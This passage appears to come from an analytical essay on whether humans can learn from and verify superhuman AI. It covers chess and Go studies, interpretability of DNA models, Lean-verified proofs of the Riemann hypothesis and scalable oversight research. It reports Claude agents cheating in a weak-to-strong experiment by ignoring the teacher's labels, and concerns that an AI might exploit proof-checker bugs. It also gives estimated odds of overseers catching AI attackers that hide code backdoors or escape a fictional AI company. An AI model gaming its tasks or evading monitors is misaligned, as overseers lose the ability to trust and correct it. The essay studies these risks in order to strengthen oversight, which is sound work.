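| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, together going from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. An average of 0.85 across eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but much less certain than the paper suggests.

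The study also had no control group, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Schut and colleagues say the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are hard to prime because they always look for non-obvious ideas. That may be right, but it would have been better to give some players strange moves unrelated to the concept. The researchers made a similar comparison when they taught a neural network, but they had only four grandmasters, who had little time to spare.

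The score may also miss some of what the players saw. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. The score counts this as a failure, though it is better than never having thought of the move.

One of the puzzles shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and end up with the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

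The grandmasters could say a fair amount about individual moves after seeing them. One player explained that a quiet queen move stopped a black knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance that the player called "not natural". But there is little sign that they could state the concept the puzzles had in common. The researchers had trouble with this too. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies. They also measured how the concepts they had found relate to ones that already have names, and found that one is connected to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These connections give some idea of what the concept involves, but a player couldn't use them to choose a move.

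### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Much more data exists for Go, where thousands of professional games are on record from before and after superhuman programs arrived. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Teachers tell students to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Silver says the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

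Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how much professionals improved. They took 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after the move KataGo would have made. The score is

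quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

so a move that costs a player three percentage points scores 97%. Average quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

The researchers also identified the novel move in each game, meaning the first one that made the game differ from every earlier game in the database. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. These small differences add up, because each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

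Shin and colleagues have three good reasons to think that players didn't improve only by memorising what the programs do. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. And it rose for replies to moves where the opponent had departed from KataGo's line, when a memorised sequence would be no use.

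So the players learned something that carries over to new positions, but this doesn't mean they understand why the programs play as they do. The early version of AlphaZero that Schut and colleagues trained also did better on puzzles it hadn't seen, and it couldn't explain its moves. People can learn to recognise a good move from enough examples without being able to say what makes it good. A professional might start considering shoulder hits on the fifth line without knowing why AlphaGo's was right.

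The programs could have improved human play without passing on any of their concepts. Professionals can now find out at home within seconds whether an idea works, and feedback that good should help them improve quickly even if every idea is their own. Shin and colleagues suggest something close to this, that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. Their data can't show whether players learned the programs' concepts or improved by testing their own ideas, because the study measured moves and did not ask players for reasons.

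### Reading biology out of DNA models

A model trained on scientific data may have found something in it that no scientist knows. Evo 2 is a good candidate because its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Working with the Arc Institute, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers and compared its features with concepts biologists already use. Many matched. ScienceBlog reports that some features correspond to the boundaries between exons and introns, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Evo 2 learned about these structures without anyone labelling them.

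These are rediscoveries, which is almost inevitable given how researchers confirm them. If they accept a feature because it matches a known concept, they can only confirm what biologists already know. A feature that matches no known concept might be a discovery or noise, and researchers need new experiments to find out which.

Even when a model's feature seems to match a human concept, the match may be only approximate. One Evo 2 feature seemed to respond to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for prophage detection, tested that feature on a new set of genomes. It responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a detector based on the feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network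 classifier that also used Evo 2. That is quite good for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages.

There is a better candidate for something new in work on Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported in January 2026. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, reads fragments of DNA that float in the blood, along with the chemical marks on them, known as methylation. A classifier built on Pleiades learned to detect Alzheimer's from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers worked out what it relied on:

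1. They trained probes on the model's activations and found that these encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which features the diagnosis depended on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.
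3. They built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. From 2,478 possible measurements (seven statistics for each of 354 regions of the genome), they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful.
4. They tested this classifier on 25 people from a different study.

The simple classifier scored 0.78 on the new group, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time. Similar classifiers scored 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using which cells the DNA came from, hardly better than guessing. Combining all three kinds of measurement gave a score of 0.84.

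Whether this is a discovery depends on whether applying a known measurement to a new disease counts as one. Cancer researchers had already studied fragment lengths, but Goodfire says nobody had applied the measurement systematically to Alzheimer's. The confirmation is also weak. With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for the fragment-length classifier and from 0.29 to 0.79 for the methylation one. The intervals overlap too much to show which classifier is better.

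The classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, which Goodfire takes as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's rather than brain disease in general. But a classifier that had partly learned how one laboratory handles its samples would also fail on another disease's data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease, and that only laboratory experiments could settle this. Tests on larger groups are under way.

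Still, interpretability seems to have been useful here. As with the knots, people used a network's sensitivity to a few inputs to decide where to look, and they could then test the idea by ordinary methods. They learned that fragment length may matter, but not why it would, and it isn't clear that Pleiades contains an answer.

### Physics solutions that nobody can follow

Not every solution a model finds will reduce to one kind of measurement. Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, worries that AI will produce working solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. Dharna and colleagues cite Krenn's 2017 work as a case where people first dismissed an algorithm's proposed experiments as impossible, then found that they were valid. Physicists can build an experiment they don't understand and see whether it works, much as a computer can check a proof that nobody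 understands. But they would also like to know why it works, so that they can use the idea elsewhere.

Krenn hopes for tools that break these solutions into parts that people can understand. Engineers make sense of most complicated machines this way, and it should work well if each part has its own function. AlphaZero's chess suggests this might not be enough. The grandmaster already knew every piece of the plan with the bishop, which was to provoke a weakness, retreat to a better square, and sacrifice material for a lasting advantage. Schut and colleagues likewise say that the elements of the concept were known but their combination was surprising. The grandmaster would have learned nothing new from a tool that listed the elements.

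It would be more convincing if physicists could use one part of a solution in an experiment the AI had not designed.

### Explanations that fail to teach

The chess and Go studies had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the AI taught anyone. *Ultra-strong machine learning* is a standard that requires one. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed it in 1988. In Michie's terms, a weak learning system gets better with data, a strong one also puts what it has learned into symbols that people can read, and an ultra-strong one makes people measurably better at the task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the last condition as

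E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h > 0.

Here τ_h is the average score on new problems of people who studied examples without the machine's explanation, and τ_ex is the average score of a similar group who studied the explanation. The difference must also be statistically significant. This standard is appropriately demanding, because an explanation that is accurate or pleasant to read still fails if people would have done as well without it.

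Some systems have met this standard. In earlier work that Ai and colleagues describe, explanations of machine-learned programs taught people a winning strategy for a simple game and helped them rediscover a method of sorting lists. But experts had to write new templates for each subject to turn the programs into readable explanations. Ai and colleagues tried to have language models do this work instead.

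They chose the task of finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to pick the test that comes closest to dividing the suspects in half. If a fraction p of them is on the smaller side, the test yields

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, and one that splits them one and seven yields only about 0.54. A logic-based system learned this strategy as a program. Language models then explained the program in plain English, and other language models graded the explanations. The researchers picked from the best-rated ones after checking them for errors.

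The analysis included 144 people, who all practised on circuits and saw whether their answers were right. Of these, 40 got no explanation, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by an expert. Everyone then solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, which all reward the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

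This is weaker evidence against AI teachers than it might seem. The expert's explanations didn't produce a significant benefit overall either, so perhaps the lesson was too short for any explanation to help. Among people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the expert's version beat the other two groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. But the researchers singled out this subgroup after the main comparison had found no significant benefit, so the result needs repeating. The language models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also far behind today's.

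The ratings are more worrying, because the language models that acted as judges gave higher ratings to the longer, more polished explanations that other language models had written, even though people learned nothing measurable from them. Ai and colleagues think the explanations took more effort to read than the problem took to solve. Kim and colleagues suggested using language models in place of human students while developing a teaching method, but this result is a good reason to test the method often on real people. Otherwise developers could spend years training interpreters to write explanations that other models rate highly but that don't help people.

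A language model that has good examples of experts at work can sometimes explain their skill better than they can. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model conversations showing how novice and expert tutors respond to children's mistakes in mathematics, and asked it to write down the steps the experts follow. Novices who read these steps came closer to the experts' standard than novices who read guidance that expert tutors gave in interviews. An AI interpreter would have to explain a superhuman model's skill in the same way, which is probably harder, because people can already do every step the tutors follow.

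### What transfers and what does not

Schut and colleagues distinguish superhuman knowledge from superhuman computing power, and teaching can only pass on the knowledge. A grandmaster can learn to consider provoking a pawn move before retreating a bishop. But finding out whether a queen sacrifice works in a particular position takes a long calculation, and AlphaZero will always be faster at that. People can run the program instead, but then they are relying on its answer.

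It is harder to estimate how much of a model's knowledge people could learn. The concepts shown to the grandmasters had passed filters that removed about 98% of the candidates, and one of those filters tested whether a weaker network could learn them from a few examples. Success with eight out of 13 is therefore weak evidence about whether people could learn the rejected candidates. Many of these were presumably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been important concepts that are hard to teach. The method also can't find a concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction in the activations.

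The learners were also a selected group. The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of ranked players, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could go beyond it. An ordinary club player would probably learn very little from the same puzzles. If this holds in other fields, a few specialists might learn a superhuman model's discoveries directly, and everyone else only through them. But specialists who learned from examples and haven't found words for what they learned can only pass on the examples. Examples are enough to spread a corner sequence in Go, but they would be a poor basis for a safety inspector's report, which other people have to be able to check.

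The grandmasters' test also measured how well they could predict AlphaZero, because the right answer was always the move AlphaZero would choose. After their lessons, they were still wrong about half the time. The positions were unusually hard, and the players had only a short time to learn. But even world champions who knew the program's goal was to win could not reliably predict its next move.

The grandmasters could trust AlphaZero's moves because those moves win games. If a broadly superhuman model gave some mistaken or dishonest answers, people learning from it would learn those too.

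## What machine-checked proofs show about checking without understanding

A computer can check a proof line by line no matter who wrote it, which gives mathematicians some protection against a mistaken or dishonest AI. But since the 1970s they have disagreed about the value of computer work that nobody can follow.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 by ruling out a smallest map that needs five. Any such map would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer showed that if four colours are enough for every smaller map, they are enough for a map containing that arrangement too. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat them by hand.

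The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning read it through and see that it worked. Nobody could survey this one, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, as in an experimental science. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, who at first proves his results in the ordinary way but later just announces them. The other Martians accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same logical form, and is better only if we have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

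An AI interpreter that gives verdicts without reasons is a lot like Simon. But the comparison fits modern computer proofs less well than it fitted the 1976 proof, whose readers had to trust programs written for a single problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking the whole theorem with a *proof assistant*, a general-purpose program for checking proofs. A proof assistant would require Simon to write out every step.

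### How a proof assistant works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Ordinary proofs leave out most of this detail. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook might write only 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A formal proof also has to cite the definition of "even" and the distributive law, which lets you factor out the 2 and needs its own proof from the axioms.

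In the proof assistant Lean, a user writes a statement and a proof as computer code. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows the rules. An AI can find the proof by any method, including lucky guesses, because the kernel checks only the steps. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true has to understand the statement and trust the kernel, but doesn't have to read the proof, which can run to millions of lines.

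Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about an AI's Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI try this unless asked to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, which probably don't share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which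 comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

This doesn't completely answer Tymoczko, because people still rely on the hardware and on whatever program checked the proof about con-leche. But they now rely on the same few programs for every theorem, and anyone can test those programs, which gives them the kind of track record a reliabilist would want.

### The Riemann hypothesis

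The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a known formula. It states that if the zeta function ζ(s) equals 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the Lean version, one line of code that also excludes s = 1, where ordinary mathematics leaves the function undefined.

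Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. Alpöge had found it with Claude, which did much of the later work in areas Alpöge had not mastered. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need 197 days to read it all. The proof checker con-leche accepted it in three minutes and 15 seconds on a computer running 64 threads.

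The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere. The communities left an explanation of the proof's ideas to later work.

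On the day Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading Masullo's draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's proof was far easier to read than Alpöge's, but that didn't make it more likely to be right.

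Mathematicians can already use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) derives a new result about functions related to zeta using only the fact that the hypothesis is true. For this kind of work, a theorem whose proof has been verified is as useful as one whose proof is understood.

But mathematicians often want a problem solved because of what they will learn from the solution. In September, Tao (2026) gave the example of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Engineers already simulate fluids well without the answer, but Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In a later post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three new AI-assisted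 results by how well people had "digested" them. The first had a readable proof, the second had a rough paper with a clear strategy, and the last, on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, had only code. All three came with Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects how well people understood the results rather than whether they were verified.

### Who shortened the proof, and what people understand

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check the next day and proves exactly the same theorems. Sernau's group also posted a readable version of about 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the compact one.

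An AI's first explanation is probably needlessly long, as optimists could infer from the shorter version, but the 220-fold reduction exaggerates this. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted to improvising a lot and expected most of the proof to be unnecessary. Removing unnecessary steps shows little about how hard the remaining ideas are.

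The original length is also weak evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it follows a 1995 account that mathematicians wrote for one another. Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to a human one's the "de Bruijn factor". If an argument that people understood in the 1990s can take 13 million lines, a length of 17 million lines doesn't show that people can't understand an argument.

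It is more informative to look at which parts of the proof people can now explain. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. The proof puts an upper limit on a weighted total that measures how far the primes run ahead of expectation. The limit is about x^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be as small as you like. It holds for every x in certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows for arbitrarily large Y.
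2. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would push the total over this limit in some window. So there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero to the right of the line with one to the left. Since there are none on the right, the remaining zeros must be on the line.

The last two stages use well-understood methods. The difficulty is in the first, which chains together about √x "theta lifts", each turning one highly symmetric function into another.

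Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound of this kind, but it reduces the bound to 13 further assumptions and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation and also leaves out the proof of the key arithmetic bound. So within two weeks people could explain why the Riemann hypothesis follows from the bound, but these accounts didn't yet explain why the bound is true. That is quick progress, though the missing part seems to contain most of the new ideas.

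The guide also shows AI interpreters working under unusually good conditions. If a guide includes a claim that one stage of the proof follows from another, someone can write that claim in Lean and check it separately. The project behind *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* did this for two of the proof's implications. Nobody has a comparable check for an English description of a language model's activations.

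An earlier result is more encouraging for optimists. In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman, using Claude, raised the proportion of zeta's zeros known to be on the critical line from just over 5/12 to just over 2/3. By November, Ye had a new proof based on older human papers. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026), Ye asked whether someone could have combined those papers' methods 26 years before Claude. If so, mathematicians already had the concepts but hadn't put them together.

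### The exponential time hypothesis

People simplified the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis much faster. The hypothesis implied that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For any fixed c > 0, this exponent is smaller than cn when n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

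Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs within days. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity that they had aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. Like a good lossy explanation, their proofs give up some of the algorithm's speed but keep the conclusion people care about. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation.

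Fortnow considered the hypothesis false before personally checking the proof. An online archive labels Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans.

Mathematicians knew long before AI that a person can check a proof as mechanically as a computer does and learn little from it. *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that in 1985 Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof by Johan Håstad. When Fortnow's adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing." Fortnow understood the result only years later, after working out a different proof with a colleague.

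These cases favour the view that a first proof is often much harder to understand than it needs to be. But people are more likely to hear about a proof that someone has simplified than about one that nobody could simplify. The proof of the four-colour theorem has been simplified, but twenty years after Appel and Haken, another team had only reduced the number of arrangements to 633, which was still too many to check by hand. Some true statements may have only proofs that no person could survey, though a machine could still check them.

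### Knowing what to prove

The cases are strong evidence that people can check more than they understand, but only when they know exactly what they want to check. Even in mathematics, the formal statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code looks right at first glance, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Buzzard also found that, of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

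A correct Lean proof may also fail to support the written explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's first result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof.

Even the statements of some theorems take a lot of work to understand. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave the real group off the list, which would make the statement false and impossible to prove.

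The claim "this model is aligned" has no exact statement. Developers could replace it with a precise one, such as "no input makes the model produce an output that a certain program flags as harmful." Someone could write this claim in Lean, because the weights completely specify the network. But a single exception would make the claim false, so a proof may not exist. This is one reason ARC looks for estimates instead of proofs.

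Even with a proof, people would need to know that the program recognises everything they consider harmful. If it overlooks some kind of harm, the claim becomes weaker and therefore easier to prove, so a successful proof would not be reassuring in the way Axiom's was. For example, developers might prove that a model never outputs a command to delete a company's files, but the model could still persuade an employee to delete them.

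## Whether weaker trusted models can vouch for stronger interpreters

A small program that people can inspect can check a proof of any length, but nobody has a similar program for checking an AI interpreter's description of a superhuman model. If only an AI is capable enough to interpret the model, people need some other way to check whether that AI interprets it correctly.

The usual proposal is to build a chain of trusted models. People start with a weak model that they can test thoroughly and use it to help check a slightly stronger one, which helps them check a stronger one still, until they have a trusted interpreter capable enough to explain the superhuman model. Each step has to bridge only a small gap in ability. Research on supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors is called *scalable oversight*. Its methods are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension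 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed an early version for tasks that are too complicated for anyone to judge, such as designing a transit system. A person H breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model X, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together are called Amplify^H(X). Training then goes as follows:

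1. X begins by answering at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. X learns to copy the person's answers to simple questions.
2. The person can now give simple subquestions to X, which lets the team answer slightly harder questions.
3. X learns to give the team's answers by itself. This makes the next team better, and the process repeats.

If all goes well, X ends up answering roughly as an enormous team of copies of the person would. In experiments on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, X never saw the right answers but learned almost as fast as a model trained on them. However, a hand-written program played the part of the person and always broke the questions up correctly. The paper acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether people can break up real questions in the same way.

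A person can understand every step of this training and still not understand the resulting model. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model may solve a task completely differently from its teachers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore describes a version in which the person inspects the model whenever training changes it, with help from the current model.

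### Weak-to-strong training

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested part of the chain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of people and large ones in place of superhuman models. A small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A large model learned from those labels. The researchers hoped the large model already knew how to do the task and only needed to be shown which task they wanted, in which case it could do better than its teacher.

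They measured the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

Strong models trained on a weaker model's answers almost always outperformed the weaker model. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to what developers do when they align a model.

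Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, with two mid-sized models between the smallest teacher and the largest student. The chain helped a lot on chess puzzles, slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

The students copied some of their teachers' errors, though larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues warn that this encouraging trend may not carry over to human teachers. A superhuman model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

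In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences after a week's work. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the right answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. Anthropic reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise.

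Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. The researchers caught this because they could still follow what the agents were doing. Anthropic warns that this might not last, and that automated researchers could eventually produce an "alien science" that people can't check.

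### Oversight as a game

None of these experiments included a model that was trying to escape supervision. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that case by having language models play four games, each between a guard and an attacker. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. A guard with rating G beats an attacker with rating H with probability

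1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so equal players each win half the time, and a guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an attacker, then compared these with its general ability, as measured by a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. They modeled skill at a game as flat until a player is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once extra ability stops helping, as happens in tic-tac-toe.

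They then estimated how well *nested oversight* would work, a chain in which each model that passes becomes the guard for the next. The table gives the estimated chance that every step succeeds when the final attacker is 400 points more capable than the first guard.

| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
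| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

These are poor odds. Even the figure for debate is hardly better than a coin toss. They are also rough estimates. In the researchers' backdoor games, even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest guards, so the 10% presumably comes from extending the fitted lines to models more capable than those they tested.

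The model is more useful for working out how many steps a chain should have. With more steps, each guard faces an attacker closer to its own level, but there are more chances to fail. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, guards have an advantage of *a* points over equally capable attackers, and the target is *d* points more capable than the first guard. With n equal steps, the chain succeeds with probability

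[1 + 10^((d/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

If a and d are both 800, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps raise this to 83% and five to 88%, but ten give only 85%. If d stays at 800 but guards have no advantage (a = 0), a single step succeeds only 1% of the time. Extra steps then lower the success rate further, because even a guard facing an attacker at its own level wins only half its games. So on these assumptions a chain can help only if guarding is easier than attacking for players of equal ability.

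In three of the four games, guards gained more from extra general ability than attackers did, so the best number of steps grew with the gap. In the fourth, which involved backdoors, attackers gained more. Two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they used ordinary models instructed to play the attackers. They also caution that in a real chain, one step may affect the next.

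### Ten links and shared blind spots

Suppose each link in a chain works with probability r, independently of the others. Ten links all work with probability r¹⁰, which is about 90% if r is 0.99 and about 60% if r is 0.95. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same formula for a model's chains of reasoning, where a 5% error rate per step can mean a 40% error rate after ten steps. To be 99.9% sure that a ten-link chain works, you would need each link to work about 99.99% of the time.

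The weak assumption here is that links fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the chain can be more reliable than the formula implies. For example, if ten links were each 95% reliable and always failed at the same time, the chain would work 95% of the time.

It is hard to make each link 95% or 99% reliable. The obvious way is to have several models check the same thing. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, and a chain of ten such links succeeds 90% of the time. But if both checkers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing, so each link is only 90% reliable and the chain succeeds 35% of the time.

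Today's models do share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two independent judges that were each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. With this correlation it is about 5%. The number of independent judges that n judges are worth is

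n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure the three leading models were worth about 1.4 judges. A panel of ten judges, which the researchers made by prompting five smaller models in two different ways, was worth about 3.5.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. This is one argument for keeping weak models in the chain. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote became only slightly more accurate, because the small models were wrong much more often.

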